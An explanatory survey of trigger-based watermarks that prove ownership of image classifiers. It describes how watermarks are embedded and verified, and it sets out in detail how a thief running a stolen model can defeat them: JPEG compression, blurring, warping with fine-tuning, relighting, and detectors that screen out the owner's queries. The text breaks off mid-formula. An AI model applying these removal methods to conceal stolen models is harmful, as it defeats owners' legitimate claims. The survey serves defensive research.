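# How Well Trigger-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks Withstand Altered Queries and Removal Attacks

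## How does a hidden trigger show who owns a neural network?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "airplane" or "bird". Training a good one takes large amounts of data, computing power and expertise, but copying it takes only the file that holds its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A trigger-based watermark gives the owner a way to recognise such a copy without access to that file. The owner trains the network to return deliberately wrong labels for a small set of inputs, keeps both the inputs and the labels secret, and later submits the inputs to any online service that seems to run the same network. If the service returns the same wrong labels, the owner has evidence of copying. The watermark does not prevent theft. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) classifies watermarking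 as ownership verification, which attributes a model after it has been stolen, and separates it from defences that detect or block the copying itself.

### Black-box and white-box watermarks

The earliest watermarks for neural networks, such as the one in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017), were stored in the model's weights, so an owner had to inspect a suspect model's weights to find them. These white-box watermarks are of little use against a thief who runs the stolen model as an online service, because users see only its answers. Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, expect a thief to give access to the weights only under litigation. Trigger-based watermarks are black-box watermarks, which consist of a behaviour that the owner can test through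 the ordinary query interface.

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) and *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (Molloy, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) established the approach. The second paper came from IBM, and later authors usually cite it as Zhang et al. Adi and colleagues started from the backdoor attack, in which somebody tampers with a network's training so that it errs on inputs the attacker chooses, and used the same weakness to show who owns a network.

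### Embedding and checking the watermark

Lee and colleagues describe one embedding procedure that fits the 11 schemes they studied. The owner first makes the trigger samples, the inputs that will call up the secret answers. Each trigger sample then receives a target label, normally one that differs from the correct answer. Finally the owner trains the network on the trigger samples and the ordinary data together. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking*, write the standard form of this training as

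minimise over θ: L(θ; D_task) + L(θ; D_trigger)

where θ stands for the weights and L for the average penalty for wrong answers on a dataset. A network can satisfy both terms because it has far more weights than its task requires, which leaves room to memorise a few exceptions.

Adi and colleagues used 100 trigger samples and added two of them to every batch, the small group of images used for each weight update. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Task accuracy (accuracy on the network's ordinary job) was 93.42% for the unmarked network and 93.81% for the network marked from the start of training. The marked network returned the target label for all 100 trigger samples.

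To check a suspect model, the owner submits the trigger samples as normal queries and calculates the watermark success rate, the share of samples that receive their target label. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) define the watermark as retained when this rate reaches a decision threshold set by the scheme. If it does, the owner claims that the model is a copy.

The count is evidence of ownership only if the owner chose the trigger samples and labels beforehand. Otherwise, anyone could feed 100 unusual images to a stranger's model, record its answers and later present them as target labels. Adi and colleagues prevent this with a cryptographic commitment. The owner publishes a string of bits on a time-stamped public record. The string reveals nothing about the trigger samples, but the owner cannot later substitute different ones. In a dispute, the owner discloses the samples and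 labels, and a judge checks that they match the published string, that the target labels are wrong, and that the suspect model returns them.

If the owner reveals the trigger samples to prove ownership, anyone who sees them can retrain the model on them to remove the watermark. The owner therefore needs either a judge who keeps the samples secret or several sets of samples to disclose one at a time. Adi and colleagues also propose a protocol that convinces a verifier without revealing the samples.

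### What a trigger can look like

The trigger is the feature of an input that makes the network give the secret answer, and most of the research since 2018 has tried different kinds of trigger. *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), the patent on IBM's method, gives an example for each of its three designs. In the Content design, the owner writes "TEST" on photographs of cars and trains the network to label them "airplane", while it still labels cars without the text as cars. The Noise design replaces the text with Gaussian noise, random changes to the pixels that follow a bell curve, and the network learns to label the noisy cars "airplane". The Unrelated design uses images from a different domain, such as a handwritten "1" that a classifier of photographs learns to label "airplane".

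These designs depend on the network learning a pattern, but the owner does not fully control which one. According to the patent, a network may memorise one particular noise sample or generalise to any noise with the same distribution. Generalising lets the owner produce new trigger samples easily, but it also makes false triggering more likely, where the network gives the target label to inputs that the owner never marked.

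Adi and colleagues used triggers that share no common pattern. Their design, which later papers call Abstract, gives each abstract picture its own randomly drawn target label, such as "automobile" in the example they print. Because the pictures and labels are unrelated to one another, someone who learns a few of them learns nothing about the rest.

Triggers made with text, noise or abstract art are easy for a person to spot. *How to Prove Your Model Belongs to You* (Li and Zhang, 2019) describes a less noticeable design, now known as BlindMark, which hides the owner's logo inside an ordinary photograph. An encoder network takes the photograph and the logo and produces a near-identical photograph. A second network is trained to distinguish originals from encoded versions, and the encoder is trained against it until the two are hard to tell apart. Meanwhile, the classifier learns to give each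 encoded photograph a random target label, using the faint difference that remains. Hiding the logo was also meant to make triggers harder to forge. When Li and Zhang put the logo "TEST" on new images, a network with a visible logo watermark returned the target label for more than 91% of them, so anyone who intercepted one such trigger sample could make others.

The remaining two designs build trigger samples from the kinds of images the classifier normally handles, because a thief who trains a new model on the classifier's answers will submit similar images. *MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) joins two images from different classes. On CIFAR-10, the owner crops images of an airplane and a car, pastes them together and labels the result "bird". The owner also trains the network on airplanes and cars mixed in other ways, labelled "airplane" or "car", so that only the owner's way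 of joining them produces "bird". An extra term in the training loss makes the network's outputs for the joined images more like its outputs for ordinary airplanes and cars.

Margin-based watermarking leaves the images alone. Kim and colleagues take ordinary training photographs and give each a random wrong label: a frog might become a "truck". Standard training tends to leave such an exception close to the decision boundary, the frontier at which a small change to the image switches the network's answer. To move the boundary away, they train on

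average over trigger samples of: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(h(x + δ), y′)

Here x is the photograph, y′ is its target label, h is the network, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and δ is a change to the pixels no larger than ε. At each step, a procedure called projected gradient ascent searches for the small change that most increases the penalty, and the network then learns to return the target label even for that altered version. The network ends up returning the target label for the whole neighbourhood of slightly altered versions around the photograph.

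All of these can work well on a model that nobody has modified. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained six of the seven, all but Unrelated, on CIFAR-10 in *ComMark*. Each reached a watermark success rate of at least 99.8%, while task accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. Their success rates diverge only under attack, partly because the triggers are built differently.

### How many matches prove copying

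Suppose the owner of a classifier with 10 classes has 100 trigger samples and chose each target label independently at random. A model not trained on the trigger samples matches each label with probability 1/10, so its number of matches follows a binomial distribution with mean 100 × 0.1 = 10 and standard deviation √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. The probability of 20 or more matches is about 0.2%, so a decision threshold of 20% would wrongly flag about one in 500 such models. A threshold of 30% would wrongly flag roughly one in 40 million.

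Measurements fit the calculation fairly well. Adi and colleagues found that an unmarked network matched 7% of the target labels on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Li and Zhang, who also drew labels at random, found 9% to 13% on unmarked networks. For margin-based watermarks, the estimate of 1/10 is conservative because the images are ordinary photographs, and an accurate unmarked model will mostly give them their true labels instead of the target labels.

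The same reasoning tells an owner how many trigger samples to embed, which matters because too many of them lower task accuracy. Adi and colleagues demand a success rate close to 100% and use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can stray from its mean, to limit the chance that guesswork reaches it. For T trigger samples, K classes and a tolerated error of ε, the standard form of the inequality is

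P(success rate ≥ 1 − ε) ≤ exp(−2T(1 − ε − 1/K)²)

With 10 classes and a required success rate of 90%, 22 trigger samples bring the chance of a false match below one in a trillion. But an attacker who lowers the success rate from 100% to 60% would escape detection at that threshold, and would still be caught at a threshold of 30%.

All these figures assume that the matches are independent, and in several designs they are not. When every trigger sample carries the same pattern and the same target label, 100 queries come close to being one query repeated 100 times. Take the handwritten "1". An unmarked classifier of photographs has no correct label for it, but will probably treat one "1" much like the next. If the class it happens to favour is "airplane", nearly all the samples match, and the chance of that is on the order of one in ten. More generally, if any two matches have correlation ρ,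 the variance of their number is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of samples and p the chance of a single match. A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard deviation in the example from 3 to about 9.9, which puts 20 matches a single standard deviation above the mean.

The patent's claim that one input is enough to detect a copy therefore seems too strong. Gu and colleagues make a better argument for the Content design, which is that a model that classifies ordinary images correctly is very unlikely to put every image with a small logo into the same wrong class. Only tests on unmarked models can support this claim. Lv and colleagues, who label all their joined images "bird", accordingly set their 30% threshold from trials on clean and watermarked models.

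### What the attacker has and lacks

An attacker may have stolen the model's weights, perhaps from a compromised server or with an insider's help. Lee and colleagues assume this attacker can fully see the model's structure and outputs and has half of a test set, but none of the original training data. Lv and colleagues consider an attacker who can only send images to the owner's service, record the confidence scores, and train a copy on them. In both cases, the attacker then runs the model behind their own interface, and Yang and colleagues stress that the owner has to test the model through that interface.

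The attacker does not know the trigger samples but may know the watermarking method. Lee and colleagues call an attacker adaptive if they know which method the owner used, and non-adaptive if they know only that the model has some watermark. Some attackers might prefer to add their own watermark and claim the model. Lee and colleagues see little point in doing only that, because the owner's watermark can still be there as evidence against the claim.

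The need to keep the model accurate on its task limits the attacker most. Setting every weight to zero would erase any watermark, but it would also make the model useless. The attacker's data and computing power are also assumed to be limited, since someone with enough of both could train an unwatermarked model from scratch instead of stealing one. Lukas and colleagues therefore count a removal attack as successful only if the resulting model has lost the watermark and kept a similar accuracy. They treat keeping the required data and computing power low as a secondary goal.

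Within those limits, the attacker can interfere at three points. An attacker who runs the stolen model can alter each query, or refuse to answer it, before the network processes the image. An attacker who has the weights can keep training the network or delete parts of it, hoping that it loses the secret answers before it loses accuracy on its task. An attacker can also train a new network on the watermarked network's answers to ordinary images. VentureBeat's *IBM's AI watermarking method protects models from theft and sabotage* reported in 2018 that IBM's original method could not protect against this form of copying.

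## How do compression, filtering and other changes to a query disable a trigger?

Someone running a stolen classifier can compress, blur or rotate every query without changing the model's weights. This is called an input transformation, or input preprocessing in many papers. The attacker does not need to know which queries come from the owner, because trigger samples and ordinary images go through the same change.

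The attack works only if the change damages the trigger more than it damages the features the network uses for its ordinary task. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-tuning Is Not Enough*, expect this to be true of watermarks in general. They reason that the network has to memorise a target label because it contradicts what the image shows, and that this memory is more fragile than what the network has learned about normal images.

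Some triggers withstand changes to the query better than others. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEW*, propose a way to measure trigger tolerance, which is how far someone can alter a trigger and still get the target label. They add increasingly strong Gaussian noise to the trigger until the target label no longer scores higher than every other label. The size of the noise at that point is the trigger's noise upper bound. A trigger with a low bound is easier to break by changing the query, but Qiu and colleagues still want a low bound because it makes the trigger harder for attackers to reconstruct.

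### JPEG compression

JPEG makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice. It first separates an image's brightness from its colour and cuts each into blocks of 8×8 pixels. It then applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 pixel values of a block as 64 coefficients:

F(u, v) = α(u) α(v) Σᵢ Σⱼ f(i, j) cos[(2i + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2j + 1)vπ/16]

Here f(i, j) is the value of the pixel in row i and column j, both sums run from 0 to 7, and α is √(1/8) for an index of 0 and 1/2 for any other. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern. Low values of u and v correspond to gradual changes across the block, and high values to patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel.

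The transform itself loses nothing. The loss comes in the next step, when JPEG divides each coefficient by a number Q(u, v), called the step, and rounds the result. A program that opens the file multiplies by the step again:

restored F = round(F / Q) × Q

The steps come from a quantisation table. In the standard table for brightness they are small for low frequencies (11 for the lowest horizontal one) and large for high frequencies (99 for the highest). The user's quality setting q then rescales every entry Q_S of the standard table. Yang and colleagues, who use the same rounding to make trigger samples, give the formula:

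Q = 50 × Q_S / q, if q is 50 or less

Q = (200 − 2q) × Q_S / 100, if q is above 50

Suppose one trigger adds a coefficient of 40 at the highest frequency. This produces a faint checkerboard in the image that changes pixels by at most 10 of the 256 grey levels. Another trigger adds a coefficient of 40 at the lowest horizontal frequency. This produces a gentle brightness gradient, from about 7 levels brighter on one side of the block to 7 darker on the other.

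| Trigger coefficient | Quality | Step | Coefficient ÷ step | Rounded | Restored coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High frequency, 40 | 50 | 99 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| High frequency, 40 | 60 | 79.2 | 0.51 | 1 | 79.2 |
| High frequency, 40 | 90 | 19.8 | 2.02 | 2 | 39.6 |
| Low frequency, 40 | 50 | 11 | 3.64 | 4 | 44 |

At quality 50 the checkerboard vanishes and the slope survives slightly strengthened. At quality 90 the checkerboard survives too. A coefficient disappears whenever it is smaller than half its step, and just above that limit rounding can almost double it, as at quality 60. (Real encoders use whole-number steps, so 19.8 becomes 20.)

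The example treats the trigger in isolation, but JPEG rounds the sum of the trigger's coefficient and the photograph's. At high frequencies the photograph usually contributes little, so whether the trigger survives depends on its own strength. At low frequencies the photograph's coefficients are large, and a faint trigger may change the rounded value in some blocks but not in others.

Large, visible triggers have strong low-frequency components, and JPEG compression changes them little. Guo and colleagues tested Shield, a filter based on JPEG compression, on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Even when the filter was strong enough to reduce task accuracy from more than 90% to 61–63%, the watermark success rate was 97% for a text trigger and 100% for a patch.

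### A faint trigger at lower frequencies

An owner who wants a trigger that is both faint and resistant to compression might therefore avoid the highest frequencies. Liu, Wu and Zhang (2022) did this in *Robust and Imperceptible Black-box DNN Watermarking Based on Fourier Perturbation Analysis*. They disturbed one frequency at a time in ordinary images and recorded how often a trained network then made mistakes. Among the frequencies that caused an error rate of at least 65%, they used a clustering algorithm to pick the group nearer the low end of the spectrum. They then added the same disturbances at those frequencies to every trigger sample, typically changing each pixel by only 3 or 4 grey levels. They gave every trigger sample a label that no ordinary image has, which on CIFAR-10 means an eleventh class.

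They compressed both the trigger samples and the ordinary test images. These are the CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network:

| JPEG quality | Task accuracy | Watermark success rate | Success rate if the owner also trained on compressed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.9% | 99% | 99% |
| 80 | 90.0% | 88% | 99% |
| 60 | 84.7% | 29% | 76% |
| 40 | 78.9% | 3% | 6% |
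| 20 | 68.6% | 0% | 0% |

A rough calculation suggests why the success rate collapses between quality 80 and quality 60. If a change of 4 grey levels per pixel is spread over ten coefficients in a block, each coefficient is about 10. Compression rounds a coefficient to zero if it is smaller than half a quantisation step. At quality 80, half a step is mostly below 10 at low frequencies. The steps are twice as large at quality 60, so many of the trigger's coefficients round to zero.

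Compression this strong also substantially reduces the accuracy of the thief's service. Across two networks and three datasets, quality 80 lowered task accuracy by less than 4 percentage points and left success rates of 82% to 89%. Quality 60 reduced the success rates to between 22% and 37%, but it lowered accuracy by between 7 and 15 points. Even those lower success rates would be good evidence of copying, since an unmarked ten-class model cannot return an eleventh label. However, a thief who notices the extra class can stop the service from ever returning it.

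Liu and colleagues also tested a low-pass filter, which deletes every frequency outside a central square of the spectrum. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, narrowing the square from a width of 16 to 12 left the trigger's success rate at 80%, while task accuracy dropped to 76.9%. At a width of 8, the success rate was 17% and task accuracy was 43.5%, so a filter strong enough to suppress this trigger also makes the stolen model much less accurate.

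Their third test mirrored the images, and they report no loss, which they attribute to the trigger's symmetry in the frequency domain. This result is hard to accept as it stands because task accuracy is also identical to two decimal places in all six comparisons, including two on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. A mirrored "turn left" sign looks like "turn right", so a network that classifies signs correctly should have made more mistakes on the mirrored images.

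### Blurring, noise and pixel quantisation

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which weakens high frequencies most. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies a wave that repeats every p pixels by roughly exp(−2π²σ²/p²). If σ is 1, a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel keeps about 1% of its strength, and one that repeats every 16 pixels keeps 93%. Blurring can therefore affect two visible triggers very differently. When Guo and colleagues blurred CIFAR-10 images until task accuracy fell to between 62% and 66%, the success rate was still 98% for the patch trigger but only 6% for the text trigger, probably because letters have thin strokes. A median filter takes the middle value of the neighbourhood instead of an average, which deletes isolated odd pixels and keeps edges fairly sharp.

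Added noise obscures a trigger but does not remove it. Over a large area the noise averages out, so a big white patch stays easy to recognise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, for example, independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically shifts the mean brightness of an 8×8 patch by only 0.0125. Triggers that depend on the exact values of individual pixels are more vulnerable to noise.

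Pixel quantisation reduces the number of brightness levels. With 3 bits per pixel there are 8 levels, each covering 32 of the original 256, and every pixel takes the middle value of its level. A trigger that brightens pixels by 4 of the original levels then leaves about seven in eight pixels unchanged and raises the rest by 32, so a faint pattern becomes scattered specks. Text and patch triggers are again much harder to damage. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Guo and colleagues, quantisation roughly halved task accuracy, but the trigger success rate remained 89% for text and 100% for the patch.

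### Cropping, scaling and rotation

Geometric changes move or resize a trigger. This can be more damaging than blurring it, because training images show ordinary objects in many positions, sizes and angles but may show the trigger the same way every time.

If the trigger is a white 8×8 square in the corner of a 32×32 image, the size of the CIFAR photographs, cropping 4 pixels from every edge removes three quarters of the square but probably leaves the object in the middle whole. Enlarging the cropped image to its old size also stretches what remains of the square by a third in each direction. Rotation also affects the edges more than the centre. Turning a 224×224 image by 20 degrees shifts a point 20 pixels from the centre by about 7 pixels, but carries the corners out of the frame. Scaling an image down discards fine detail, and scaling it up makes the trigger larger. In both cases the software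 calculates new pixel values from several old ones, which smooths the pattern slightly.

A trigger's survival under one of these changes does not reliably predict its survival under another. In *Free Fine-tuning*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2022) compared two triggers on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. When the trigger was the word "TEST" written on the image, rotating the image by 20 degrees reduced the success rate to less than 14.3%, but scaling left it at 91.3%. Their own design uses the image background as the trigger, which a small second network attached to the classifier recognises. Depending on the classifier, this trigger kept a success rate of 71% to 88% under rotations of up to 20 degrees, but only 35% to 45% when they scaled images by a factor of 0.7.

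### Reconstruction by an autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. Lukas and colleagues used lists of 64 to 512 numbers for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each. An autoencoder trained only on images without triggers should rebuild ordinary content well but fail to reproduce a mask or noise pattern that was not in its training images. In their tests, it removed two watermarks on CIFAR-10, the Abstract and Noise designs. But the method needs an autoencoder good enough to keep the classifier accurate, and Lukas and colleagues knew of none for ImageNet.

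### Warping the image and retraining the network

Guo and colleagues built a stronger attack by chaining several changes. Their transformation enlarges a 32×32 image to 160×160 pixels. It then applies a median filter to every fifth row and column, starting from a random position, which leaves a faint grid. Next, it applies a random affine transformation, such as a small shift or rotation, and an elastic distortion that bends the image irregularly. Neither can move a pixel more than 15 positions horizontally or vertically, or about 3 pixels at the original size. Finally, it shrinks the image back to 32×32.

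Transforming the queries also makes the network less accurate on ordinary images, so the attacker fine-tunes it, or trains it a little further. Guo and colleagues collected 25,000 unlabelled images, transformed them, labelled the transformed images with the stolen network, and trained the network on those labels for ten passes through the data. The images did not have to resemble the original training data. For example, they could come from CIFAR-100 for a CIFAR-10 network.

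They tested four kinds of trigger with 100 samples each. Three were a patch, a text and unrelated images. The fourth consisted of faint perturbations that place an image close to the decision boundary, and there the network learns to return the true label. Unmarked networks get many of those labels right anyway, so Guo and colleagues set the decision threshold at 60% for perturbations and at 20% for the rest. The fine-tuning in this table used unrelated images:

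| Attack on CIFAR-10 networks | Task accuracy | Perturbation | Patch | Text | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92–94% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 89–91% | 97% | 59% | 79% | 71% |
| Transformation alone | 82–85% | 43% | 9% | 11% | 6% |
| Transformation and fine-tuning | 87–89% | 47% | 3% | 6% | 8% |

The transformation weakens the watermark more than fine-tuning does, and fine-tuning restores about half of the lost task accuracy. Fine-tuning on images similar to the original training data brought task accuracy back to between 89% and 91%. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning was also necessary to disable the patch. The transformation alone left a success rate of 20%, above the 10% threshold that Guo and colleagues used there, and fine-tuning lowered it to 5% or less.

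These success rates are the lowest of five runs, which favours the attacker, but Guo and colleagues report that the averages lead to the same conclusion. Because the service distorts the same image differently each time, an owner could submit every trigger sample repeatedly and check whether the target labels come back more often than they would from an unmarked model. Guo and colleagues do not explore this possibility.

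### Changing the light

Random warping suits small images better than large ones. Run Wang's group at Wuhan University, which also wrote *Free Fine-tuning*, looked for a change that would look natural on detailed photographs. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Vulnerability of DNN Watermarking*, a study from October 2022, relit the images. For a face they use

new image = old image × f(N, L′) / f(N, L)

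where N describes which way each part of the surface points, L is the estimated original light, L′ is the new light, and f calculates the shading. The attacker chooses the L′ that most changes a face-recognition network's internal description of the image, but may alter each of the nine numbers that describe the light only up to a fixed limit. For visible triggers, they added a detector that finds the unusual region so that the attacker can relight it more strongly. The attack does not change the weights.

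Relighting nearly eliminated watermarks triggered by an unrelated image, cutting their success rate from 90% or more to between 3% and 12% on both ImageNet and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Text triggers held up better, with success rates of 55% to 68% on ImageNet. On CelebA their success rate fell to between 41% and 51%, and with the detector to between 31% and 35%. Relighting had little effect on an emoji sticker, which had success rates of 87% to 90%. Wang and colleagues could weaken the sticker by adding image scaling, but task accuracy then fell from 90% to 50% or lower.

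The reported average attack success rate of 60.9% is the share of trigger samples that no longer get the target label. It does not account for a decision threshold. An owner who needs 30% of the samples to match would still have recognised every network with a text trigger.

Wang and colleagues also ran the attack by Guo and colleagues on the same networks. On ImageNet it reduced task accuracy from 49–69% to 13–35%, so the stolen model would be nearly worthless. Guo and colleagues had tested the attack only on 32×32 images, and it evidently does not carry over unchanged to larger ones.

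### Are query changes the greatest threat to a watermark?

In *Free Fine-tuning*, Wang and colleagues call input preprocessing the biggest threat to watermarks, because it usually works on any model, largely regardless of training data, and without knowledge of the watermarking scheme. But Lukas and colleagues, who tested eleven schemes in 2021, found that query changes often lower a watermark's success rate without removing it. The two groups disagree largely because they tested different things and defined removal differently.

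Lukas and colleagues tested seven query changes, and only the mirror flip moves any part of the image. Yet moving parts of the image seems to weaken triggers most. When Guo and colleagues left out their median filter and kept the scaling and warping, the success rates on CIFAR-10 changed by at most 3 percentage points. Some of the changes Lukas and colleagues tested were also very weak. Their Gaussian blur had a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.3. If the unit is pixels, the nearest neighbour gets at most 0.4% of the central pixel's weight, and the image hardly changes. Other settings were harsher, including JPEG compression at quality 5.

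Lukas and colleagues define success more strictly. The attacker may lose no more than five percentage points of task accuracy, and the trigger's success rate must fall below a threshold measured on unmarked networks. Used alone, the transformation by Guo and colleagues fails the first criterion on CIFAR-10 because it lowers accuracy by 8 to 10 points. Relighting also fails, because it lowered accuracy by at least 8 points wherever it weakened a trigger substantially. When Guo and colleagues combine their transformation with fine-tuning, the attack meets the accuracy criterion, with a loss of 4 or 5 points using unrelated images and 2 or 3 using similar ones.

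Whether a trigger counts as removed depends just as much on the threshold. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues arrived at thresholds of about 7% for the Content design, which includes text triggers, and 49% for the Noise design. The transformation alone leaves a text trigger with a success rate of 11%, which counts as removed at the 20% threshold of Guo and colleagues but as retained at 7%. After fine-tuning, the rate is 5% or 6%, below both thresholds. The comparison is only approximate because thresholds depend on the trigger and its labels, but it is consistent with the accuracy figures.

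Larger images probably favour the watermark's owner. Lukas and colleagues generally found watermarks harder to remove on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, partly because attacks reduced task accuracy more on ImageNet. Warping showed the same pattern in the relighting study.

The measurements indicate that a query change becomes dangerous once the attacker also retrains the network to cope with it. They do not establish that query changes alone are the gravest threat, at least for visible triggers and a thief who wants to keep the model accurate. Nearly all of this evidence dates from 2020 to 2022 and comes from convolutional networks. Yang and colleagues still used ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 for their main image tests in 2025. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, might react differently to a shifted or compressed trigger.

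### Training on altered trigger samples

An owner can prepare for these attacks by altering the trigger samples during embedding, so that the network learns to return the target label for the altered versions too. Guo and colleagues propose this defence, which they call watermark augmentation, in response to their own attack. At each training step, they apply a transformation of random strength to the trigger samples. They tested the networks against their transformation, but not against the full attack with fine-tuning.

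Training with the same transformation that the attacker used kept success rates at 99% to 100% on CIFAR-10 and 94% to 100% on CIFAR-100. Training with other transformations gave less protection. With sheared trigger samples, which lean to one side, success rates were 58% to 90% on CIFAR-10. With rotated samples, they were 85% for perturbations and 73% for unrelated images, but only 23% for the patch and 15% for text, which fell below the 20% threshold.

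The benefit of augmentation was just as uneven against relighting. In the tests by Wang and colleagues on CelebA, it raised the success rate of unrelated-image triggers from 10% to 86%, but that of text triggers only from 50% to 55%. Putting at least two copies of the text trigger on each image raised its success rate more, to 62%. Both groups trained these networks knowing which attack they would face. Guo and colleagues leave open how well augmentation would work against an attacker who knows the owner has used it and adapts the transformation.

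## Can whoever runs a stolen model recognise the owner's queries and refuse to answer them?

Distorting every query makes the service less accurate for ordinary customers. An operator who could pick out the trigger samples would need to interfere only with those. Query screening puts a detector in front of the stolen model, and the model answers normally unless the detector flags an input. The watermark stays in the weights, but the owner can no longer demonstrate it through the interface.

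Hitaj and Mancini (2018), in *Have You Stolen My Model?*, gave an early description of the attack. Whoever runs the stolen model uses a detector to flag queries and answers the flagged ones with a random label, because a refusal might make the owner suspicious. To limit the training needed for the detector, Hitaj and Mancini removed the stolen network's last layer, ran photographs and abstract pictures through the rest, and trained a small classifier on the resulting features. Across five ImageNet networks, the classifier sorted 93% to 96% of test images correctly.

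They conclude that fewer than 10% of the trigger samples would get past the detector, too few to alarm the owner. Whether that is true depends on the number of classes. If the detector catches a share d of the trigger samples and the model has K classes, the owner should see

expected success rate = (1 − d) + d/K

With d = 0.9 and ten classes, this comes to 19%, just below a decision threshold of 20%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, an unmarked model would match only about 0.1% of randomly drawn target labels. Ten matches in 100 would then be overwhelming evidence of copying, provided the owner had set the threshold with the number of classes in mind.

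False alarms also lower the model's task accuracy, because the random label returned for a flagged image is nearly always wrong. A detector that flags 7% of ordinary images lowers accuracy by up to 7 percentage points.

### Detection by reconstruction error

Hitaj and Mancini trained their detector on examples of likely triggers. An autoencoder needs only ordinary images, and a badly rebuilt query is then a sign of a trigger. Lee and colleagues tested this kind of screening in their 2021 study, revised in 2023, as one of six attacks on 11 watermarking schemes. Their detector works as follows:

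1. The operator trains a separate autoencoder on the ordinary images of each class.
2. The operator sets limits on the reconstruction error so that at most 0.1% of the autoencoders' own training images exceed them.
3. When a query arrives, the stolen network classifies it, and the autoencoder for the class it returned rebuilds the image.
4. The detector compares the two images in three ways: the sum of the absolute pixel differences, the square root of the sum of their squares, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which treats both images as probability distributions.
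5. If any of the three exceeds its limit, the service returns a random label.

Lee and colleagues trained the autoencoders on half of a test set and then tried the detector on equal numbers of trigger samples and ordinary images, so guessing would score 50%. It reached at least 85% on 38 of the 55 watermarked models. These are the results for six of the schemes (MNIST contains handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet small photographs in 200 classes):

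| Detection accuracy | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 98.3% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 79.6% | 89.2% |
| Noise | 98.4% | 97.8% | 99.6% | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| Unrelated | 98.3% | 97.9% | 49.7% | 39.4% | 86.7% |
| Abstract | 99.5% | 87.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% | 81.0% |
| BlindMark | 94.8% | 85.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 87.1% |
| Exponential weighting | 62.5% | 85.5% | 78.0% | 55.5% | 82.0% |

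The BlindMark row weakens the case for hidden logos. Zheng Li and colleagues designed BlindMark to evade a detector and reported that it did. Lee and colleagues attribute that result to a naive version of the attack.

However, 85% accuracy is a lenient standard for the attacker. Because the test was balanced, the miss rate for trigger samples and the false-alarm rate add up to 30% at that accuracy. If all the errors are missed triggers, the owner still has a success rate of about 37% on a ten-class model. If they are all false alarms, 30% of ordinary queries get a random answer. At 95% accuracy the two rates add up to 10%, but only 18 of the 55 models reach that level, none of them trained on TinyImageNet or CIFAR-100.

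Those two datasets have the most classes and therefore the fewest images for each autoencoder. Half the test set provides 500 images per class on CIFAR-10 but only 25 on TinyImageNet. Training on 25 images exposes an autoencoder to little of the variation within a class, and limits set on the same 25 images are likely to be too strict for new ones. The Unrelated result of 39.4% is possible only if the detector flagged at least 21% of the ordinary images, far more than the 0.1% it flagged during training.

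Exponential weighting was the hardest scheme to detect overall. Like margin-based watermarking, it uses ordinary images with wrong labels, and Lee and colleagues attribute its resistance to these images coming from exactly the same distribution as the training data. The detector still did better than guessing on all five datasets, probably because of its third step. If the network labels a photograph of a frog "truck", that step sends the image to an autoencoder trained only on trucks, so the wrong label can reveal that an ordinary image is a trigger.

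### The capsulation attack

An owner may be unable to keep the design of the triggers secret. A court has to check that the trigger samples are genuine, so Li, Wang and Zhu argue in *Measure and Countermeasure of the Capsulation Attack* (2023) that the method for generating them must be public. An attacker can use the same method to produce as many examples as a detector needs. In the capsulation attack, the attacker generates some trigger samples, adds an equal number of ordinary queries, trains a classifier to separate them, and wraps the stolen network in this filter. Whenever the filter flags an input, the service changes the network's answer.

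Li and colleagues measure a scheme's security against this attack with the score

CAS = 2 × (1 − highest AUC)

AUC is the probability that a filter rates a random trigger sample as more suspicious than a random ordinary image. The score is 1 if the best filter does no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.5), 0.2 if its AUC is 0.9, and 0 if it separates the two perfectly. Nobody can try every filter, so a measured score is only an upper limit on the true score. Li and colleagues tried four simple filters, the most complex of which was a shallow neural network, and found that more complex filters and more examples lowered the score. A large pretrained network might well lower it further.

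Their remedy reverses the usual procedure. Instead of turning a secret into unusual images, the owner picks ordinary training images and calculates the target labels from them:

l₁ = L(Key ‖ c₁), and lₙ = L(bₙ ‖ cₙ) for later images

b₂ = h(Key ‖ c₁), and bₙ = h(bₙ₋₁ ‖ cₙ₋₁) after that

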